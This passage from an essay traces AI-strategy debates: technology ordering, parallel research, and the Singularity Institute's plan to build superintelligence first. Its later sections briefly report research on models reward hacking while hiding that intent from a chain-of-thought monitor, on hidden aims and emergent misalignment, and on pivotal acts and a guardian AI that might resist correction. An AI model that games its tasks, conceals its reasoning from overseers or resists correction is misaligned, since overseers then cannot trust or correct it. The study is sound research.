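Errors in the inputs matter much more. People should go ahead at once if the yearly danger is 3 per cent, but wait 29 years if it is 0.1 per cent. They should also go ahead at once if research removes only a hundredth of the transition risk each year, because waiting then achieves too little.

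The same formula can roughly represent the person-affecting view. About 0.9 per cent of people die each year, which brings the yearly danger for someone alive now to about 1.4 per cent and cuts the best wait from 14 years to five. In 2026 Bostrom published a much fuller model for people now alive. A government afraid for its own survival would also want to move sooner. If it thought it had a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, its best wait would be two years, although the rest of the world would be better off if it waited longer.

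The example assumes that safety research makes steady progress however long people wait. If researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by experimenting on systems much like it, the first years of waiting may achieve little. A pause would then be more useful later, after those systems exist but before the most dangerous ones do.

### Starting early for the sake of safety

Another reason to hurry is that spare computing power builds up during a delay. Suppose the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, and somebody discovers how to write a superintelligent program fifteen years after computers first become powerful enough to run it. Ten halvings make computing 1,024 times cheaper, so the money that would once have run one copy can now run about a thousand. AI could then go from unimpressive to overwhelming very quickly. Billy Brown made a similar point in 1998.

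Bostrom thought that such a leap would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. An AI would also be harder to contain by limiting its access to computers, because it would need fewer of them. Small projects could compete more easily with large ones, and he thought large projects were more likely to take care. The one possible advantage he saw was that a single group might take charge and prevent later conflicts.

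If this is right, delaying the software while chips keep improving could make the eventual change more dangerous. But people usually hurry AI by spending more on it, and much of that money goes to better chips and more of them. Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware was probably undesirable on the impersonal view. It would leave less time to prepare, and it would let people build AI by brute force, without understanding it well enough to control it. Slowing chips and software together would avoid the sudden leap, although he doubted that anyone had much influence over the pace of hardware.

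He also described an argument for starting dangerous research early precisely because it is dangerous, and found an example in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. The argument is that society needs a long time to prepare but will not take the danger seriously until a large research effort is under way. An early effort will take longer because its tools are primitive, so starting immediately gives society the most time to prepare.

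If an effort begun today would take thirty years, and one begun in twenty years would take twelve, starting today would bring the technology forward by only two years and give society eighteen more years of serious preparation. The argument depends entirely on society using those years well. Bostrom did not endorse it, and he disliked the general strategy of trying to use people's biases to steer them, because it makes honest discussion harder.

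### Should uploading come first?

In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. His main exception was if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading, because nanotechnology would help greatly with that. By 2014 he was unsure whether anyone should push for uploading.

Supporters expected uploads to be safer than AI because people already know what human minds can do, uploads would have human motives, and the change might be slower. Bostrom saw problems with each reason. Knowing what a person can do does not show how that person will behave after engineers redesign their mind. A crude copy might lose the original's values, and even an accurate copy of a decent person might behave badly when offered control of the world. He also saw no clear reason to expect a slower change.

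Research on uploading might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Scientists who learned how parts of the brain work could use that knowledge to build AI that imitates the brain in some ways without copying any person. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would probably be more dangerous than other AI, because its builders could copy mechanisms they did not understand and it would not inherit human motives. He called this kind of link, in which work on one technology tends to produce another, a technology coupling.

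If uploads came first, humanity would still have to survive the later arrival of AI. Suppose AI carries a 30 per cent risk if it comes first, uploading carries a 15 per cent risk, and having uploads would cut the later risk from AI to 10 per cent. Uploading first would then give a 76.5 per cent chance of success (0.85 × 0.90), compared with 70 per cent for AI first. But if half of all attempts at uploading produced neuromorphic AI instead, with a 50 per cent risk, the chance of success would fall to about 63 per cent.

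Uploads could greatly help with the later transition to AI. If they ran 100,000 times as fast as human brains and their makers had a six-month lead, they could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years working out how to make AI safe. Bostrom thought uploading first would probably reduce the danger from AI, but he could not tell whether it would reduce the total danger. The approach appealed most to people who were very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem themselves.

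He was more favourable to intelligence amplification. It would speed up work on both AI and its control, but he thought control depended more on insight and less on trial and error, so smarter people would help more with control. He therefore tentatively supported it, although it would probably bring superintelligence sooner.

### Vast stakes and tiny chances

Numbers as large as those in *Astronomical Waste* can seem to justify anything. Suppose a fundraiser says that a donation has one chance in 10^20 of bringing the settlement of space forward by a second. On Bostrom's higher estimate, the donation has an expected value of a billion lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save with the same money. But nobody can check that probability, and a rival fundraiser could claim the same one for a project with the opposite aim.

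This is a serious objection to using such figures to decide where to give money, but it is much weaker against Bostrom's preference for safety over speed. He was comparing two effects on the same future, so its size cancels out. His concern about existential risk also did not depend on tiny probabilities, since he put the total risk at 25 per cent or more. The objection is stronger against claims that a particular person or project will reduce the risk, because the effect may be tiny or even harmful. Multiplying that effect by a huge number does not help donors choose a project if they cannot tell whether it makes extinction more or less likely.

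### Can anyone choose the order?

Another common objection is that holding back a technology is futile because scientists will eventually invent whatever is possible. Bostrom noticed that researchers use this argument against cuts in their funding but almost never against increases, although it should apply equally to both. National self-interest might explain the difference. If a country expects a harmful technology to be invented anyway, it can gain a small benefit by developing the technology itself, while everyone shares the harm.

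He also answered the objection, arguing that even if every possible technology arrives in the end, it matters when each one arrives, who has it first, and what defences exist by then. For example, delaying a weapon by ten years is useful if a defence against it will be ready in five.

Showing that the order of technologies matters is easier than knowing how to change it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which still does not exist, so anyone who hurried AI in 2000 for that reason did so needlessly. In 2002 Bostrom made an exception for research that helps attackers and defenders equally, which he thought could be useful in the hands of responsible countries. Nearly every country considers itself responsible, so governments could use this exception to justify almost any arms programme.

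People have tried to favour defence since at least China's Warring States period. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg cites the Mohists of that period, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours. They also developed defensive methods and took them to cities under attack, hoping to make conquest impractical. But a ruler whose own cities are safe can attack others with less fear of retaliation.

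A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it. For AI, this could mean alignment research, better defences against engineered diseases, or narrow systems that do useful work without general intelligence. Of the three, alignment research is the most closely tied to the development of dangerous AI. An AI that reliably does what its owners want is safer but also a better product, and its profits can pay for a more powerful successor.

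## Trying many methods at once or understanding one first, 2000 to 2026

Bostrom's proposal was about the order in which whole technologies arrive. People who decide to build AI must also choose a method, and Yudkowsky's first answer had been to try every promising one at once. This can mean working in parallel, where several teams each follow one approach, such as copying the brain or evolving programs, and people use whichever succeeds. It can also mean combining methods, where one team puts several techniques into the same machine and hopes that together they will do what none can do alone.

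Having separate teams try different methods spreads the risk of failure, and each team may still understand its own method thoroughly. If the methods are combined in one machine, its behaviour depends on how the parts affect one another, so its makers may not understand it even if each part has an expert who understands that part.

### Why several attempts are better than one

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) advised the US Air Force on when to pay for rival designs. He thought the case for doing so was clearest when the advance would be large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

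Nelson published a fuller analysis in 1961. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reviews its main example, a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests all its prototypes and then finishes only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

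| Prototypes built at once | Average cost | Average time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, because it often keeps the Air Force from finishing a poor design. The third is worth buying only because time is valuable.

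Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype and starting a second only if the first disappoints. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is about $146 million, so working in parallel is better. If a month's delay costs only $400,000, building one prototype at a time is cheaper. Anyone who believes that 150,000 lives are lost for each day without superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to want many teams working at once.

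Parallel work also helps when any single approach will probably fail. If ten methods each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. But research teams often share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the whole field lacks some necessary idea, in which case every method fails. Otherwise, each method has an independent 20 per cent chance. Each one still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45 per cent.

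The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In May 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing the explosive material and expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the officials' ranking of the methods changed several times. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the project gave up on its centrifuge plant less than a year later. The method of separating uranium atoms with magnets, which the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* calls a "latecomer", became essential.

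A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, put two methods of concentrating it into production. One used magnets, and the other forced a uranium gas through porous barriers. Both were still in doubt well into 1944, so the Army added a third, which used heat, as a backup. The Army needed all three to make enough material for the war's only uranium bomb.

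By then the rival methods had become stages of one process. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, the heat plant raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.9 per cent, the barrier plant to as much as 23 per cent, and the magnets to as much as 90 per cent.

This also looks like a success for combining methods, but the engineers knew what each stage was supposed to do and could measure its output. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, a chapter of the official 1945 report on the project, that the theory of the barrier method was "well understood" by December 1941. The methods also all produced the same substance, so the choice between them didn't affect what the bomb would do. Different ways of building a superintelligence, however, might produce minds with different goals.

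### When the first success ends the search

In Nelson's example, the Air Force can inspect every prototype before committing to one. A superintelligence that takes control as soon as it works would leave nobody a chance to compare it with the alternatives.

Suppose five teams each follow a different route to superintelligence, and only one route is safe. Each team would take 20 years on average, and its chance of finishing in any given year does not depend on how long it has been working. Together, the five teams succeed at five times the rate of one team, so the first superintelligence arrives after 4 years on average instead of 20. Each team is equally likely to be first, so the first superintelligence has a one in five chance of being safe.

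| Teams at work | Average wait | Chance that the first is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route only | 20 years | 100% |
| Safe route and two unsafe ones | 6.7 years | 33% |
| Safe route and four unsafe ones | 4 years | 20% |
| The same five, with the safe team working four times as fast | 2.5 years | 50% |

The deaths during the delay do not justify racing. Ending death 16 years sooner would save roughly a billion lives, but an 80 per cent chance of killing everybody amounts to more than six billion deaths on average.

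The result depends on which teams are already working. If the safe team is working alone, adding four unsafe rivals cuts the chance of a good outcome from 100 to 20 per cent. If the four unsafe teams are going ahead anyway, the safe team should join them, because that raises the chance from zero to 20 per cent. A test that could reliably identify the safe machine before anyone switched it on would remove the danger, but the wait would again be 20 years. Parallel work gives both speed and safety only when several of the routes are safe. With five safe routes, the wait is four years and the first machine is always safe.

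### Minds made of many parts

The case for combining techniques starts from how the brain works. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from a great variety of simple processes rather than one perfect principle. In his example of a child stacking blocks, one process finds a block, another picks it up and another puts it on the tower, and none of them involves understanding what a tower is. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006) he added that people are resourceful because they have several ways of thinking about a problem and can switch when one fails.

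Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build AGI soon, turned a similar idea into software. In his OpenCog system, several components shared a memory. One reasoned from uncertain facts, another evolved small programs, and a third allocated the system's attention. Goertzel hoped that when one component's process got stuck, the others would help. For example, if the reasoning component faced millions of possible deductions, it might use a pattern learned by another component to select the promising ones.

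The Singularity Institute and Ben Goertzel's own company gave OpenCog its first funding in 2008, Goertzel recalls in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

Yudkowsky had also started with a combined design. His plan of 1999 and 2000 gave the AI a separate module for each subject, such as computer code or a company's accounts. Each module would represent its subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how they served a purpose, and invent something new. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another. He wrote this for a book that Goertzel co-edited. In another chapter, *Essentials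 of general intelligence*, Peter Voss proposed fewer, closely connected components and thought existing computers were good enough to start building.

On his website, Yudkowsky later wrote that he no longer thought his theory was useful for building an AI, although it was still a decent guess about how human intelligence evolved. Minsky could likewise be right about brains without giving engineers a good way to build an AI. Evolution added mechanisms over many generations, and a failed mechanism killed only the animals that had it. An engineer who joins 5 components creates 10 pairs that might interact unexpectedly, and one who joins 20 creates 190. Testing each component alone reveals little about how any pair will interact.

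### "Fewer of the available methods"

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the best argument against restricting the choice of method. He made it in 2008 in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, as part of a longer exchange that included his objection that a careful project would probably not finish first. The argument below is put together from several of his comments.

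1. People who study safety without a definite AI design will probably miss something important.
2. Making an AI safe will take longer than building the first powerful one.
3. A project that insists on solving safety first will therefore probably lose the race.
4. The first powerful AI is likely to be the one that matters.
5. The careful project is therefore unlikely to affect humanity's future.

Yudkowsky answered that safety was a way of doing AI research that ruled out large groups of designs as unstable, not a part that somebody could add to a finished AI. He said he had already worked out a few basic problems that looked to him certain to be fatal, and that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding them.

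Legg replied that his point still held, because Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many around the world, attempting an even harder version of the problem "while using fewer of the available methods". Another commenter, pdf23ds, responded that if Legg was right, "then we're all doomed". Legg may well be right about who will win, but his argument is no reason to expect the winner's machine to be safe.

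Vladimir Nesov, who also answered Legg, thought there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. He thought a team should use a design it knew had even a 1 per cent chance of working if disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely. He would accept any method, and wrote that people should build "superintelligent lobster clusters" if those would lead to a good future. The early Yudkowsky had also been willing to accept any method, but unlike Nesov, he had not insisted on knowing where it would lead.

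Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. Nesov thought safety required such precision that an almost safe design would still fail. In the example of the five teams, if safety researchers could give each of the four unsafe routes a 25 per cent chance of turning out well, the overall chance of a good outcome would double from 20 to 40 per cent. If they could manage only 1 per cent, it would rise to just 20.8 per cent, and they would do better to help the safe team work faster. Nesov made one exception, for the chance of persuading the leading team to stop and let safety researchers redesign its AI.

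A commenter called Yvain suggested that a careful team should keep studying safety until the last moment it could start building and still beat its rivals. This is sensible if the team can see how close its rivals are. If it can't, it may start building too early out of fear, and its rivals may do the same.

Carl Shulman addressed this kind of fear in a reply to another reader, Phil Goetz, who had compared the case for Friendly AI to Pascal's wager. Shulman accepted that a more reckless rival could justify cutting back on precautions, but he warned against using that argument in a biased way.

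Suppose a rival's AI has a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If you are careful, your own risk is 30 per cent and you have a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. If you hurry, your risk is 50 per cent and your chance of finishing first is 60 per cent. Hurrying raises the chance of a good outcome from 28 to 34 per cent. But if the rival's risk is really 60 per cent, hurrying lowers the chance from 49 to 46 per cent. Most builders know their own precautions better than anybody else's, so they can easily overestimate how much riskier a rival's AI is than their own.

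The following year Legg compared the institute's approach to betting on one horse. He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and study safety in the background. When one team began to pull ahead, everyone would work on making its design as safe as possible. This would provide the benefit of parallel work if the leading team was willing to slow down and its design could still be changed.

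### Techniques that nobody understands

Yudkowsky objected more broadly to builders who hoped to succeed without finding out how intelligence works. In his 2007 essay *Artificial Addition*, he imagined people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers make calculators by storing individual sums. Some hope to copy the brain's arithmetic neuron by neuron or to evolve a solution. All these methods avoid the question of what addition is, and someone who answered it could build a calculator quickly.

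In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky applied this to two popular techniques. Users of a neural network cannot see how it reaches its decisions. Evolved programs may do well on a test without pursuing the programmer's aim. He thought that piling up working algorithms without a deep understanding of the whole might produce a powerful AI whose makers had no good reason to believe it was friendly.

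He did not think mathematical notation solved the problem. In the 2008 discussion he complained that many people label things they do not understand and then write a logic about the labels. He wanted researchers to identify the parts of their design they did not understand and examine those first.

People have often made useful things before understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and engineers built steam engines before there was a science of heat. Engineers built better boilers after earlier ones exploded, but this approach works only when failures are small enough for people to survive and study.

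### Goertzel's plan to learn by building

Goertzel thought the early failures would be small. In his 2010 essay for the IEET he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably cause human extinction. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

1. Very few possible minds would be friendly to humans.
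2. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level will quite probably improve itself very suddenly.
4. Unless somebody has proved its design safe, an AI that does this will probably have no respect for human life.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but doubted the rest. Human values had changed many times, and he thought they were fairly robust. He accepted that a sudden leap was possible, but expected progress to be gradual until an AI had plainly matched a very intelligent person.

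He also doubted that anyone could prove a powerful AI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

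Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in 2008. When Samantha Atkins asked how anyone could be completely certain that an AI was safe, he said he was not looking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what the AI was meant to do, and a proof that its design matched the statement as long as the chips worked. Goertzel's second point still applies to this more modest aim, because somebody has to write the statement.

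Goertzel proposed learning from experience instead. Researchers would build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behaved, ethically as well as intellectually. They would then develop a theory from the results. Humanity would decide together whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build a guardian AI to prevent disasters. He thought avoiding AGI because of speculative worries would also kill people, and suggested the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!"

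By 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began by agreeing that involuntary death is bad, that technology could prevent it, and that humanity was on a risky course. They disagreed about how much anyone could learn before it was too late.

Goertzel's plan is reasonable if early systems are both safe to study and similar enough to later ones. A robot butler too weak to seize power cannot show what it would do if it could. The risk also grows with the number of experiments. If a hundred teams each run a 0.1 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is about 9.5 per cent. In his last step, Goertzel assumes that people will stop and choose together once they have a theory, although he wrote in the same essay that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological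 progress.

### A simple method and a great deal of computing

Neither Goertzel's components nor Yudkowsky's modules led to the strongest AI systems. In his plan, Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He did not think adding a lot of knowledge would be enough either. He believed earlier researchers had chosen simple theories because they had small budgets and weak computers.

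The large language models that took the lead after 2020 are trained by a fairly simple procedure. A program shows a neural network part of a text and has it predict the next word. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the right word more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes a 2020 paper in which OpenAI found that larger networks predicted words better, while details such as a network's width or depth made little difference over a wide range. This finding helped start a race for computing power. In 2022, DeepMind reported that larger networks also need more data.

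The computer scientist Richard Sutton had drawn a similar lesson in 2019 from the history of chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs, and general methods that used more computing power kept outperforming those programs.

Yudkowsky was wrong to bet against scale, although developers have since added further training by trial and error and tools such as web search. His warning about understanding was much more accurate. The developers who got ahead used the kind of opaque network he had worried about, and nobody had to work out what intelligence is first. Legg's forecast that less restricted teams would move faster was also correct.

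### What researchers can see inside the networks

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model describes the school method of carrying the one. The example extends Yudkowsky's parable, because the engineers had built a machine that could add without knowing how it did so, and then had to examine its internal workings to find out.

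The result also partly supports Minsky, because the two processes work together and arose from training without anyone designing them. A single network can therefore contain a combination of mechanisms that is harder to understand than Goertzel's, because no programmer chose the parts. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a fraction of what the network was doing.

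Training can also have unintended effects. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. None of the examples concerned ethics or humans and AI. Yet on a set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the rate was as high as 50 per cent for a newer model. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

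Goertzel could fairly point out that researchers discovered all this by building systems and experimenting on them, and would probably not have discovered it by theory alone. But the knowledge has often come after the systems were already in use. For example, Claude broke into real computers in 2026, and Anthropic analysed the reasoning behind the break-ins only afterwards. Goertzel's plan also required humanity to stop and decide together what to do next, and that has not happened.

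### Many methods for safety

Trying many methods is easier to defend in safety research than in building superintelligence. A method for detecting deception that fails in the laboratory usually wastes time and money, whereas a superintelligence that goes wrong could kill everyone. Developers can also combine the safeguards that work.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify that aim. The three teams that could examine the model's training data and internal workings succeeded, using several techniques that included searching the data and studying features inside the network. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed.

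Relying on one technique would have been risky. Many researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features that people can interpret. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team moved much of its effort elsewhere.

Several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 30 per cent of dangerous acts would together miss 2.7 per cent. If all three always miss the same tenth of dangerous acts but are otherwise independent, and each still misses 30 per cent overall, they would together miss about 11 per cent.

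Safeguards that seem sensible alone can weaken one another when combined. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks, which worked well. They then tried punishing the model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it was going to, so the monitor stopped catching it and the researchers lost their best view of what the model was doing.

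## One group acting for everyone, 2004 to 2025

A team with a safe method would still have had to decide whether it could use that method without asking anyone else. Yudkowsky gave up the quickest route to superintelligence but still thought a small group should build it. For about ten years, the Singularity Institute planned for a careful team, its own or one very like it, to create a superintelligence with good goals before anyone else created one with bad goals.

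### "Someone has to do it"

The reasoning, put together from the institute's statements, was as follows.

1. Somebody will eventually build superintelligence, because no treaty against it would hold.
2. The first superintelligence will probably decide humanity's future.
3. If its makers are careless, it will probably kill everyone.
4. Almost nobody else is trying to build a safe one.
5. People who understand the danger must therefore build a safe one first.

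Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued for the first step much as Vinge had, saying that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They also warned of an arms race in which whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed might win. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky summed up the institute's thinking as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

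A reply from the institute's side in the discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* defined success as actually constructing a Friendly AI, and added that an organisation not trying to build one would be very dangerous. The fourth step was largely true at the time, but a group can be the only one attempting a task and still be unable to do it.

*Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* quotes Carl Shulman as saying that one of the main purposes of keeping the team small was to let it stop and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. This is an advantage over a large company, whose investors and employees would lose a great deal if it stopped.

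To address fears that the institute's team would impose its own values, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had reflected for longer, and then act on that. He hoped this would give outsiders less reason to fight over who built it. But the AI would consult humanity's wishes only after the team had switched it on, so nobody else would have a say in whether to take that risk or in how the AI should combine conflicting wishes. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

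By 2013 the plan was less definite. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, asked whether the institute should plan to build its own AI or produce research for everyone to use. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so the institute's mission was to get it done, though not necessarily in-house. The institute's new bylaws that year committed it to building a superintelligence only "as necessary".

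### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money was later cited in the paper that introduced bitcoin, began arguing against the plan in 2004. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates his message "SIAI's direction", about the Singularity Institute, to 23 October of that year. He suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes, such as intelligence amplification.

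Nine years later, in the discussion under his post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Wei Dai (2013) explained his main fear. He was worried that Yudkowsky would solve the philosophical problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. An AI that acts on human values needs some account of what those values are, and philosophers have found it very hard to settle such questions. Another participant quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who reported that about 1,000 professional philosophers surveyed typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 on major questions.

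Yudkowsky replied that the true answers should fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. He thought most philosophers worked so differently from him that their failures were weak evidence about his chances. Dai pointed out that the inventors of several theories Yudkowsky admired had also missed problems that others found later.

Even a team that seldom fools itself can be wrong most of the times it decides to go ahead. Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a real solution and, if it fails, a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing it has found one. It will believe it has succeeded 14.5 per cent of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), and only about a third of those beliefs will be correct. If its chance of fooling itself is 1 per cent instead, 84 per cent will be correct. Shulman's team that can stop is therefore safe only to the extent that it can tell a real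 solution from a false one.

Another participant doubted that a team would have to solve these problems, since it could build a machine that left its owners in control, or one that pursued what they would have wanted after longer thought. Dai answered that every design would have hard problems, such as defining what it means to remain in control. He was also pessimistic about leaving AI to many competing groups, because careful developers would fall behind each time they stopped to make a new system safe. He thought only a "singleton", a single authority able to stop the competition, could prevent this. So he did not oppose one power deciding for the world, only a small private team creating it.

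### The argument reopened in 2025

In 2025 Dai returned to the dispute and argued that the institute's plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy. This countered a possible defense of the plan, that it was worth trying because nobody had known how hard alignment would be and it might have proved easy.

Dai's central reason was that some safety problems are "illegible", meaning hard to see or to explain to decision-makers, so a small team could fall into a trap it did not know existed. He also objected that the team would rely on its own untested moral philosophy, put the whole world at risk without its agreement, and leave a few people in a position to seize enormous power. He thought the plan had also encouraged the race. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and he co-founded DeepMind ten years later, after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to an investor.

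In the comments, Dai focused on secrecy. A team that hurries and hides its work cannot get as much scrutiny as published cryptography, and even there researchers have found years later that some security proofs rested on false assumptions.

Suppose a design has five fatal flaws, and each reviewer has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each flaw. Ten reviewers will find all five only 57 per cent of the time, while fifty almost always will. But if everyone on a team shares the assumption that hides a flaw, adding more people who share it will not help. Dai wanted thousands of leading researchers to examine a design over years or decades. He also considered Yudkowsky overconfident, and asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team.

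Several commenters defended the plan, at least in part. One thought Dai was blaming it for the effects of Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, which had probably brought attention and money to AI but didn't depend on his planning to build anything. The commenter also thought DeepMind's founders had no reason to race against the institute, because they followed a very different line of research and probably did not expect it to produce a powerful AI. The point about DeepMind seems right. The overall effect of the talks is hard to judge, because they also helped to create the field of alignment research.

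The same commenter argued that nobody could avoid the other faults. A large international laboratory would also rely on untested philosophy, miss hidden problems and put a few people close to great power. If it waited for the world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first. He also doubted Dai's preferred alternative of producing more geniuses, because existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and a larger number might just speed up both.

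If every possible builder has these faults, that is a good reason for nobody to build. It supports a small team building only if someone else is certain to go ahead anyway and the team would be safer. Another defender took roughly this position. He thought no one should build AGI, and he had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. But he also thought that if someone was going to build AGI, it might be right to build it first, provided you could actually align it. Dai would not endorse even that, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

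### One act instead of a permanent ruler

By about 2015 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had scaled back their plan for their first AI, from looking after humanity's whole future to carrying out one "pivotal act". The act would be large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world, and people could then take as long as they needed to decide what to do next. In 2017 the institute made this its official strategy and proposed building an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed to end the period of acute danger.

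Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that designs tiny machines to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He said he did not recommend this and used it to show roughly how much power such an act would need.

The narrower aim reduces the philosophical problem, since an AI that only has to disable chips does not need a complete theory of human values. It does little to address the lack of consent, because destroying the chips would be an attack on the property of nearly every country. An AI able to do this could also do many other things if its makers had misjudged it. Dai also doubted that the plan would work, because everyone would start making new chips the next day. To keep the world safe, the AI would have to keep stopping them, which would make it a kind of permanent government.

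Ben Goertzel had proposed such a government openly. In essays from 2011 and 2012 he described an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than humans and connected to worldwide surveillance systems and a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, and help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be designed with a strong reluctance to change its goals, rapidly make itself more intelligent, or do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

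Goertzel's guardian comes closer to respecting consent than the chip-destroying machines, because most people would object to having their chips destroyed. It would also give humanity the time to study superintelligence that his plan to learn by building required. But its builders would have to make it interpret these limits correctly while it controlled the world's surveillance, so they would face much of the alignment problem before they had the extra time to solve it. A mistake could also be very hard to undo, because a guardian designed to resist changes to its goals might resist correction.

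In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised groups that plan to perform a pivotal act. He worried that the intention would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. If other developers and governments learn that a laboratory hopes to shut them down by force, they have reason to distrust it, hide their own work and go faster. People inside the laboratory also have reason to fear one another, since each may wonder who will control the act. Critch distinguished a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, which the world might reach through many separate steps by companies, governments and the public, without one group forcing it on the others. For example, a laboratory could use its AI to show governments how dangerous the technology is and help them control it.

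This shows that supporters of pivotal acts should count the harm done by years of preparing for an act that may never happen. It does not prove that governments would act in time, which those supporters doubt.

### The unilateralist's curse

Dai and Critch mostly questioned the judgement or motives of the people who would act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed that unilateral action will happen too often even if everyone means well and nobody is biased.

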